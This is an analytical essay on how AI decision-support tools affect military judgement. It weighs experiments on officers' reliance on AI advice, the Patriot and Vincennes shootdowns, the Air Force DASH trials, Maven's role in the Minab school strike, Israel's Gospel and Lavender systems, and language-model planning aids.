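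Officers can prefer human advice and still rely too much on AI. Suppose they review 100 proposed strikes, of which 60 are justified. They approve 80 when the proposals come from software and 90 when the same proposals come from colleagues. They trust the software less, but at least 20 of the strikes they approve on its advice are unjustified. If 95 of the strikes were justified instead, officers who approved 80 would be rejecting at least 15 good recommendations and relying on the software too little. The gap between software and colleagues is ten strikes in both cases, so it doesn't show whether officers rely on AI too much or too little.

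The West Point study's strength is that every aircraft had a right answer, so the researchers could count how often people followed wrong advice. Cadets followed it less often than civilians did, but they still followed it sometimes. The two results are compatible, because soldiers may prefer human advice on strikes and still accept some of a machine's mistakes.

Participants may have been more reluctant when civilians were at risk because a wrong approval would kill people, and the officer who gave it could share responsibility with an intelligence officer but not with a program. They may also have assumed that a human analyst had considered things the system had not, such as who else lived in the building. The gap disappeared when participants had fuller information, which fits the second explanation somewhat better because more facts about a target do not make a program any more responsible.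 But those facts could make an officer feel better able to defend the decision, so the result does not rule out the first explanation.

### When the organisation sets the pace

Some testimony from the war in Gaza seems hard to reconcile with these experiments. In April 2024, the news outlets +972 and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each proposed target and adding only "a stamp of approval". Sources also described an internal assessment in which about one identification in ten was wrong.

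The Israeli military disputed this account. It called Lavender a database for organising and cross-checking intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not by itself make someone a lawful target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required in an identification.

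Even if the testimony is accurate, it can be consistent with the Israeli experiment. A participant in a study can reject a strike without slowing anyone down, but in a war, an intelligence officer's superiors set rules for how much evidence a target needs and how many targets the unit should produce. An officer who is sceptical of the software may still approve its suggestions if the rules require it. To learn whether the software made the checks so short, we would need to know how long officers spent on targets that human analysts proposed.

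Individual experiments can therefore miss over-reliance that comes from higher up the chain of command. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote the procedures rather than with an operator's automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and involved the Patriot air-defence system. An automated aid made an error, but established practice also favoured the automatic settings. Testing how much Patriot operators trusted computers in general would not have revealed that practice.

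### Cadets at a gun sight

The AI seemed to make no difference in an Australian experiment, which therefore found neither deference nor clear distrust. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers from all services at the Australian Defence Force Academy for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*. First-year students could not take part, and almost half of the participants had taken a course in military ethics.

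Each participant played a gunner who used a camera and a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached the colleagues. In half of the possible scenarios the stranger carried a gun, and in the others a camera or a phone. Participants could shoot by clicking the mouse or let the clip run to its end. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

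Some clips had on-screen boxes and labels that imitated object-recognition software. Some labels were right and others wrong, but the researchers did not detect better decisions with the right labels or worse decisions with the wrong ones. The researchers' explanation is that participants gave the labels little weight because they were confident enough in what they could see for themselves.

Another possible explanation for this result is that software is easier to ignore when it leaves the hardest part of a decision to the user. The labels identified objects, but the gunner had to judge intent. The briefing warned that civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a correct "rifle" label would not have settled whether to shoot. The West Point aid, in contrast, fully answered the question that participants faced.

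The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The 81 participants made 972 decisions, or 324 for each type of clip if correctly labelled, wrongly labelled and unlabelled clips were equally common. That is about enough to detect a change from 70 to 80 per cent correct, but probably too few to detect a change of five percentage points. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in only about 8 per cent of the rounds where they received it. Wrong labels could have misled the Australians about as often without the researchers detecting it.

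### What senior officers say they would trust

These cadets may command companies in a few years, but they are a long way from running a corps. The evidence on more senior officers comes from surveys of their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgement.

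The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left a person with some control and was subject to international oversight. They tried to balance harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and those who wanted Congress to approve the use of AI tended to trust it more. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. Rank made only a limited difference, but everyone in the sample was fairly senior, so the results don't show how captains and generals compare.

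Lushenko presents his survey results as evidence about strategic deliberation, but they seem to be better evidence about battlefield technology. Brookings' *Trust but verify*, which appears to describe the same experiment, says the experiment varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technologies to see how they affected officers' willingness to work with the technologies on the battlefield. An officer who reads about a precise, lethal machine under human control is probably imagining something like a drone. It isn't obvious what precision or lethality would mean for software that advises a president on whether to blockade a port.

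Lushenko argues that attitudes toward AI carry over between levels. The officers he surveyed have to connect tactical actions to campaigns and to the aims of a war, so he expects them to consider similar factors whenever they judge AI. He cites a study by Miron and colleagues (2025) of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. By his account, those officers considered factors similar to those in his own survey when they judged AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions.

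He also cites research, including his own 2024 study with Robert Sparrow of American cadets, in which service members distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. The two findings are compatible, because people can consider the same factors at every level and still weigh them differently, so their trust in AI can vary by level. An officer might want human control over both a drone and a planning program but insist on it much more strongly for the drone.

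A more basic limit of trust surveys is that people may not act as they say they would. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology in the expectation that it will perform reliably, but his survey could only record what officers said about hypothetical systems. The officers may also have given answers they thought their profession approved of. Lushenko expects this pressure to be strong in the military, where leaders set the culture.

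The West Point study suggests that people's attitudes to AI may not predict how they respond to its advice. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 compared with 0.59), yet they changed their answers much less often. When the advice was wrong, how much people trusted AI did not significantly predict whether they followed it. The cadets were also more likely than the civilians both to see many beneficial uses for AI and to worry that it was dangerous, and on balance they disagreed that it was more accurate than people. Likewise, knowing that a general reports moderate trust in AI might not help predict how many mistakes the general would catch in a machine's plan.

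### Rank, task and stakes

The studies used different tasks and different measures of reliance:

| Study | Participants | Decision | Measure of reliance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify an aircraft | Changing an answer after advice | Most switching among people with a moderate background in AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Identify an aircraft | Following wrong advice or failing to follow right advice | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
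| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Approve a strike | Approval by source of information | Less approval when the source was AI |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | Correct decisions with and without labels | No detectable effect |
| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | Judge hypothetical AI systems | Stated trust | More trust with human control and oversight |

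We can conclude very little about rank from these results. Cadets made decisions with an aid, while senior officers answered questions about trust, so any difference between the two groups could come from the method rather than from rank. The comparison between cadets and civilians is about training, knowledge and skill, since neither group holds a command.

The task seems to matter more. People relied least on AI when they could judge the evidence well themselves. The Australians could see what the stranger was holding, and the cadets were good at telling aircraft apart, while many of the civilians were close to guessing. Soldiers who resist AI at a gun sight may therefore do so more because they trust their own eyes than because they distrust machines. If so, officers in a headquarters should resist AI less when it summarizes a thousand intercepted messages and they have no time to read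 the originals. None of these experiments tested that kind of work.

Higher stakes made the Israeli participants more reluctant to rely on AI, but the danger in that study was that a strike would kill civilians, which participants could avoid by refusing. Refusing is not always safer. A corps commander who rejects a correct warning of an enemy attack could lose far more soldiers than one who believes a false alarm. At the strategic level, both fighting and not fighting can lead to disaster, so higher stakes would not necessarily make national leaders more sceptical of AI.

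### How to compare levels of command

No study has yet tested the same aid at several levels of command. Such a test would have to separate the officer's rank from the level of the decision, because colonels and captains usually make decisions at different levels.

An experiment could have captains, brigade staff officers and war college students all work on two problems, a company attack and a corps advance. They would all get advice from the same program, with planted errors that a careful reader could catch by checking the attached documents. For example, the program might recommend sending tanks over a bridge that an engineer's report describes as too weak. The researchers would count how many planted errors each officer accepts and how much sound advice each one rejects. Other groups would get the same advice presented as a staff officer's, or no advice at all.

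If captains and war college students accept similar numbers of errors in the company attack, but both accept more in the corps advance, the level of the decision matters more than rank. If the war college students accept fewer errors in both problems, rank or the experience that comes with it is the more likely cause. Because the errors are planted, researchers don't have to agree on the best plan for a corps, but the test measures only whether officers notice factual mistakes, not whether they choose a good strategy.

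Such a study would take a lot of officers' time. To have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the civilians (8 per cent compared with 18 per cent), researchers would need about 175 pieces of wrong advice in each group. If each officer met two planted errors, that would take roughly 90 officers of each rank, and somewhat more because the same officer's answers tend to be similar. A participant can identify an aircraft in ten seconds, but might need half a day to study a corps plan. Staff and war colleges could reduce the extra time needed by planting the errors in planning exercises that their students already have to do.

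## How does AI support change tactical decisions?

The best evidence about AI in command comes from tactical decisions, where armed forces have tested software, used it in several wars and investigated some of the failures.

### What suits machines and what works against them

Spotting a vehicle, tracking an aircraft and matching a weapon to a target are good tasks for software because they come up thousands of times, radars and cameras provide data that software can use, and people can often check the answer soon afterwards. Kahneman and Klein set much the same conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

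Sensors also collect far more data than people can review. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Without software, nobody would look at most of those images, so even a mediocre program can be useful.

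After a strike, a drone's camera usually shows within minutes whether the missile hit the building, but it may never show whether the building contained what the planners thought it did. Crews can therefore become very good at hitting targets without learning that some were wrongly chosen, and software trained on those targets would repeat the mistakes.

The enemy also tries to make the software fail. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The same article reports that Project Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those figures are at least two years old. The software has probably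 improved, but the camouflage may have improved too.

Jamming can cut the link between a sensor and the software or feed the software false positions. A program trained on clean data may then give a confident answer based on bad data, and a crew under attack may have only seconds to notice the error.

### Two air defence mistakes

Air defence crews have worked with automated advice under time pressure for decades. Official inquiries into two of their worst mistakes found nearly opposite failures.

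On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose computer tracks and classifies objects on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq.

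The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its equipment had lost power. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. They fired, and the board found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

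On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classed that aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach might have worked well against a mass missile attack, but in 2003 Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

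When enemy missiles are so rare, even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. The real error rates are not public, but suppose the software detects every enemy missile and misclassifies only one friendly sortie in 1,000 as a missile. It would raise 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A crew told that the software is 99.9 per cent accurate with aircraft could easily think an alarm is almost certainly real.

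On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. Its crew shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military investigation, compared the crew's testimony with the ship's recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The wrong code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, if an operator's equipment was still set to listen there. Fogarty concluded that the combat system had worked as designed, and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have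 played a major role in the incident.

Later writers have used the shootdown to support opposite claims. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat it as a case of algorithm aversion because, in their account, the crew overrode the computer's correct identification. P. W. Singer writes in *Wired for War* (2009) that the ship's computer displayed the airliner as an F-14 and that the crew trusted the display more than the raw data.

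The investigation doesn't fully support either account. The system had recorded the aircraft's height and code correctly but had not identified it as an airliner. A person reported it as an F-14, and others treated that report as fact. The crew also had trouble seeing the evidence against the report, because the large screens did not show altitude next to the aircraft's symbol. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude several times from a smaller display. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

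No simple rule about trusting machines would have prevented both mistakes. The *Vincennes* crew might have spared the airliner if they had trusted the recorded data more. The Patriot crew killed two allied airmen because they trusted the computer. They needed a reason to doubt it, such as radar data from other units, or time for the Tornado's flight path to stop looking like a missile's.

### The DASH experiments

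In 2025, the US Air Force tested several newer AI tools that do more than classify what is on a radar screen. It did so in three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Most participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a command post. Software companies and an Air Force team built the tools within a week or two and tried them in simulated fights in Las Vegas.

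Deb Henley of Air Force public affairs wrote the official release on each run. The releases are often misquoted because the runs tested different tasks.

| Run | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Work out which actions against a target or other object are possible, permitted and desirable | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH 2 | Choose the best available weapon system for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people |
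| DASH 3 | Build a whole course of action, including supporting aircraft and routes | Under a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people | 97 per cent viable and tactically valid for the best machine solutions, 48 per cent for people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a first run in which American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then similar ones with new software. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because everyone worked without the software first, some of the improvement may have come from practice, though practice alone is unlikely to explain the sevenfold increase in speed.

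The claim that AI was about as accurate as people but much faster often refers to DASH 2. The Royal Australian Air Force's short summary of that run, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, calls the recommendations "comparably accurate". The original claim, in Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, concerns only the matching of weapons to targets. Henley gives no accuracy figure for people, but reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 per cent.

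Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, sounded less satisfied in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He described a comparison in which people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

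Both descriptions of DASH 2 can be true. If people and software each get 70 per cent of their plans right, about one of the people's three plans will be bad, compared with three of the software's ten. At the same accuracy, the software gives an officer more bad plans to find, and much less time has gone into making them.

AI tools can also produce far more solutions than anyone could read. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 12 seconds per solution, an officer would need 20 hours to read one company's output. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions, and the officer would see only those at the top.

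The 97 per cent figure comes from DASH 3, which also included British crews. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* attributes it to the best machine solutions. Seven teams had built tools for this run, so the comparison is between the best of several tools and people's typical performance. The release doesn't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans scored or the test for "viable and tactically valid".

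The experiment's conditions were unusually hard for the human planners. Its director, Colonel John Ohlund, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that he wanted to push them beyond their normal training. Most knew air operations, but they also had to deal with a disabled naval vessel and a strange electromagnetic signal. They had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, and under pressure they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. They also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual classified networks.

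The makers of the best tool had prepared its data by hand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the algorithm could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever the data changed, and the comparison between one minute and 19 minutes does not include those hours.

DASH 3 makes it plausible that software can beat tired people at an unfamiliar, data-heavy planning task, but the two percentages compare machine-made plans with human-made ones. A commander would also want to know how good the final choice is when an officer works with the tool, since a person and an aid together can do worse than the aid alone. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. In a real operation, it matters more whether the teams fixed the rest than how fast the first draft appeared.

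In May 2026, the Air Force combined the three tasks in a follow-up called MASH. A participating officer said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and could do five or six with the tool (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Ohlund said his staff were still analysing the data (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The release has no figure for validity, which matters because errors can accumulate when one program passes its output to the next. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 73 per cent of the time.

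### Twenty people and two thousand

Palantir's Maven Smart System is a software platform that grew out of Project Maven. Unlike the DASH tools, it is in wide use. CSIS describes an operator using one screen to select a target that AI has detected, compare the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, time and fuel, and order the strike. A Pentagon official quoted by CSIS said that before Maven, people had to move the same information by hand between eight or nine systems.

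*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study, claims that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell, which many consider the most efficient in American military history, had more than 2,000.

The hundredfold saving is hard to interpret because Probasco does not say, where she makes the claim, whether the two cells matched in number of targets, speed or accuracy. Her evidence comes from interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and from watching one development exercise. The corps fired at practice targets, with no enemy trying to hide from it or kill its staff, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war.

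Some of the work may also have shifted to people outside the cell. At least 21 software and AI companies helped develop the system, and soldiers had to ask developers for improvements when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate. The cell's count of 20 excludes those developers. But even if a fair count showed a tenfold reduction in staff rather than a hundredfold one, a commander would have good reason to want the smaller cell, because a headquarters of 20 is much easier to move and hide than one of 2,000.

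Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each to strike a target or dismiss it. If 20 people worked in parallel, each deciding alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. If they worked in pairs, each pair would have 36 seconds.

### Maven in the war against Iran

CSIS reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It says this is ten times what was possible before Maven existed, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier figure. Military Times reports that Anthropic's language model, inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

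On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on anonymous interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. The Pentagon had not released its report by late September.

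The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By about 2017, it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and satellite images from 2018 show a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In 2026, that database still listed the site as a military facility, and the site went into Maven as one.

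Leaders in Washington had demanded an overwhelming first blow, which left staff less time to finish the target list. With Maven, part of that work took several minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut the number of specialists who assess risks to civilians, from ten to one at US Central Command, and none of them reviewed the school.

According to the officials, some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made a typical error of omission, because they took the absence of a warning to mean that the site had passed a check. It isn't clear why they expected the AI to flag such problems. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

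Some former military officials blame the Minab school strike on people rather than AI, because people had failed to update the data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says humans make the final decision about what to strike. The article adds that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

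But the bad data doesn't excuse how the command used the software. An old record is much less dangerous when somebody spends an hour studying the site and looks at a recent photograph. Maven shortened the work that might have prompted someone to look, and the cuts removed a specialist who might have looked anyway. An hour of careful work on the wrong record can still end in the wrong answer, so we can't be sure that either the longer work or the specialist would have saved the school.

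After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some. Software could therefore have done the check that some staff had wrongly assumed it was already doing.

### How volume overwhelms review

When software nominates more targets, more errors can get through even if the software is no less accurate. For example, if a program nominates 1,000 targets and 10% are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors lets 50 through.

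Now suppose the program nominates 5,000 targets, and a tenth are still wrong. The reviewer has the same number of hours, so he has a fifth of the time for each target. If he now catches only a fifth of the 500 errors, he lets 400 through, which is eight times as many as before from five times as many nominations.

| Nominations | Share wrong | Errors caught | Errors let through | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
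|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | Half | 50 | 5.3% |
| 5,000 | 10% | A fifth | 400 | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 2% | A fifth | 80 | 1.6% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer approves every correct nomination. In the bottom row, the software is five times as accurate as before. An approved target is much less likely to be wrong than in the first row, but more errors get through, 80 compared with 50. Someone who wants each strike to be more reliable will therefore prefer the better software, but may not if their concern is the total number of deaths.

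An army could hire more reviewers, but to let only 50 errors through in the second row, they would have to catch 450 out of 500 (90 per cent), far more than the reviewer caught when he had plenty of time. If old data limits how many errors reviewers can catch, as it did at Minab, extra reviewers who look at the same record won't help much.

The catch rates in this example are assumptions. Experiments on time pressure and on consistently accurate aids make it plausible that reviewers check less, but nobody has published how many errors reviewers catch in a real targeting headquarters.

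### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the other main case of high-volume targeting. The Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while the Lavender system concerns people.

In November 2023, the Israeli military described its Gospel system as a way to produce targets at a fast pace, with an analyst checking each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said earlier that year that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in a day. Neither statement gives the number of targets that were correct. Even when a target is correct, in the sense that a militant does use the building, a commander should sometimes leave it alone because of the families upstairs.

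Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that the Lavender system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said that commanders accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant, which was a human decision unrelated to the software's accuracy. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

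The flat denial is hard to reconcile with a talk that a senior Israeli officer in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, gave in 2023, before the war. He described a machine-learning tool that started from known members of a group, looked for people with similar features and ranked them. He said the unit had used it in the fighting of 2021. His talk does not confirm the other officers' account of how commanders used Lavender in 2023 and 2024, which still depends on anonymous testimony.

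The internal check that found about one identification in ten to be wrong reportedly covered a random sample of several hundred people. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 were not militants. The overall rate may well have been different, because people the system ranked lower were probably harder to identify correctly, and because people in a war change phones and move house. No independent group has tested either system. No comparable error rate exists for lists that Israeli analysts compiled by hand, so nobody outside the military can say whether the software made identification better or worse.

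### Do more lawful targets mean less restraint?

Yahli Shereshevsky, who worked on *Black Box Warfare*, and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that AI erodes restraint in the use of force when it supplies many more lawful targets, even if the software eventually produces target lists with no errors.

Under the law of war, commanders may attack only military targets, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. They judge this for each attack, and the law does not limit the number of attacks. When analysts took days to find each target, an air force could run out of targets while it still had bombs. This shortage limited the destruction, although nobody had designed it to protect civilians. Software that finds targets faster can remove this limit without anyone breaking the law.

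Suppose an air force used to strike 100 targets a month, with one expected civilian death per strike. With AI, it strikes 1,000 a month, and better intelligence lowers the expected deaths per strike to 0.4. Expected civilian deaths still rise from 100 to 400 a month, even though each strike is less harmful than before and every one may be lawful.

People who favour AI in targeting reply that better identification can spare civilians. Software might detect that a building has become a school, find an hour when the street is empty, or suggest a smaller bomb. The new check in Maven is an early example. A longer target list also doesn't oblige anyone to strike everything on it. A commander who has enough missiles for 100 targets but knows of 1,000 can pick the ones that matter most and endanger the fewest people, which wouldn't be possible with a list of only 100.

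Which argument is right in a given war probably depends on what limits the number of strikes. If bombs, aircraft or political will are scarce, a longer target list mostly improves the choice of targets. If targets are scarce, a longer list mostly adds strikes, and civilians are better off only if the harm per strike falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes grows. In the example, ten times as many strikes would leave civilians better off only if the expected toll per strike were below 0.1. A faster campaign might also save lives by ending a war sooner, though this is hard to demonstrate.

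The wars in Gaza and Iran do not settle whether AI support led to heavier bombing, because leaders in both wanted heavy bombing from the start and might have ordered it with worse intelligence if they had lacked the software. But the shortage of targets that Kochavi described seems to have once limited the bombing in Gaza. In Iran, leaders in Washington demanded an overwhelming first strike, and Maven made it easier for a tactical staff to find enough targets for it.

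## What happens when AI prepares the options passed between levels?

Tactical staffs can now find a thousand targets in a day, but deciding what the strikes are for is mostly the work of the operational staff above them. The operational staff receives an aim from its superiors, such as reopening a sea route, and turns it into tasks for the units below: one division takes a port by Tuesday, another guards the road inland, and the air force attacks coastal missiles first. It also condenses reports from those units for its commander and for leaders further up.

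Software that helps the staff of a higher headquarters can affect people who never use it. A vehicle-recognition program that mislabels a bus makes an error about one target, but if a planning aid leaves a usable port off its list, every division, brigade and company below may plan around a worse one. They would not learn from their orders that another port was available.

### How a program writes a course of action

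An early example shows the steps clearly, although its models are now long out of date. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planning aid that they built at the US Army Research Laboratory from OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It works like this:

1. Standing instructions tell the model that it assists a commander. They include short extracts of doctrine and require each plan to be feasible, acceptable in cost, suited to the mission and clearly different from the others.
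2. The user supplies the mission, a description of the terrain, and a list of every friendly and enemy unit with its position.
3. The model writes a plan with a name, a summary and one order for each friendly unit. It can choose between two kinds of order: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
4. The program draws the plan on a map. The user types corrections, and the model rewrites the plan.
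5. When the user approves the plan, the program plays it through in a simulator and reports the score and the losses.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the aid in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. A battalion-sized force of 16 units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The aid produced its first drafts in seconds. Its best version scored 3.4 per cent less than a human expert on average, but lost more friendly units. The comparison was uneven, because the expert steered the units throughout the battle while the aid gave each unit a single order at the start.

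The small gap in scores is less impressive than it looks. The 50 simulations of each version covered only five plans, and the game plays out in nearly the same way each time. Most of the enemy force defended fixed positions, so the test did not address Thunholm's objection that a real enemy reacts. The human corrections also contained much of the planning. In one, the human supplied most of a plan by telling the model to send only the scouts to a certain bridge, split most of the remaining force in two and send both halves towards the enemy's artillery.

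The scoring also suits a single battle better than a campaign. Losing a friendly unit subtracted ten points and destroying an enemy unit added ten, so trading one for the other left the score unchanged. An operational commander who needs the same tanks next week might refuse that trade.

### The Army War College trial

*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long classified war game in late May 2025, in which the US Army War College tried a language model, Scale AI's Donovan, on operational planning. The players included staff officers from a theatre army, the army headquarters for a whole region, well above a corps. The organisers found Donovan weak in calculation, geography and long-term memory.

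Donovan generated likely movement times from its data instead of calculating them, and its poor handling of geography made them even less reliable. For example, if 200 vehicles drive 120 km at 40 km/h, 100 metres apart, the first arrives after three hours, but the column is about 20 km long, so the last arrives half an hour later. If a language model gives the plausible answer of "three hours", a planner who relies on it may send the next column into a traffic jam.

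The system also could not recall earlier rounds of work unless its users managed its memory for it. In a week-long game, a restriction the staff agreed to on Monday could be missing from Thursday's draft. Wilcox and Pfaff give no error rates, so it is unclear how often the system's weaknesses spoiled a plan. They add that the flaws remained because the programme paying for the licences did not allow the government to fund improvements.

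A second game at the college, in July 2025, exposed a problem with the users. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that turned to Donovan as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. About half an hour into the game, the players realised they lacked the resources for the plan. One still defended it because "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call this evidence anecdotal, since it comes from one team in one game.

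### Did newer models do better?

An exercise at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, had a more encouraging result in November 2025. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), written by instructors and students of the college, describes the exercise in Small Wars Journal. Hauck (2026) also covers it for the college's public affairs office in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. Two groups of 16 officers played the staff of a joint task force in the Pacific. After three days of planning, they war-gamed their plans with a language model as referee. The model estimated losses, fuel stocks and the new positions of units after each turn.

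The two groups with AI completed nine turns in total in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two. The article reports this as a fivefold gain. But if the two groups shared the nine turns, each completed four or five, and the gain may be closer to twofold or threefold. On the sixth turn, the model identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base, which the supply planners had missed. The groups with AI also found 40 per cent more risks and possible branches than the others. The article doesn't report how many of the extra risks were serious, or whether the college assigned officers to the groups at random.

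The college had prepared a workaround for each weakness that the War College found. Its staff gave the model tables for calculating the effects of missile attacks, and students laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map. When the session exceeded the model's memory, officers re-entered the background information. They also had to correct the model when it underestimated enemy missile salvoes. The exercise is decent evidence that a well-prepared staff can get useful work out of a language model, but it hardly tests whether the models had improved.

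The most recent test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), covered twenty models, including some released in the summer and autumn of 2026. It tested them on mission analysis, the step in which a staff works out what its orders require. For each of ten invented crises, a model read ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts listed 1,257 things that the briefs should contain or avoid, and another AI model marked the briefs against this list. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right.

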